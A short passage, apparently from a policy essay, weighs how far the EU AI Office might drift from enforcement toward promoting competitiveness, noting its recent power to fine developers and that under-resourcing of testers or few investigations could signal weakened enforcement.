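The comparison is imperfect, partly because the Office's power to fine developers is only a few months old. Few frontier developers are European, so competitiveness means something different there. The Office has also had the job of promoting European AI from the beginning, alongside enforcing the law, so a turn toward competitiveness would be a smaller change. Too little is known about its staff's careers to say whether recruits from industry have affected it. And the Commission could weaken enforcement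 without amending the Act, by giving the Office too few testers or opening hardly any investigations. No change of name would show when this happened, so outsiders would have to look at how many models the Office evaluates and how often it uses its power to demand documents.
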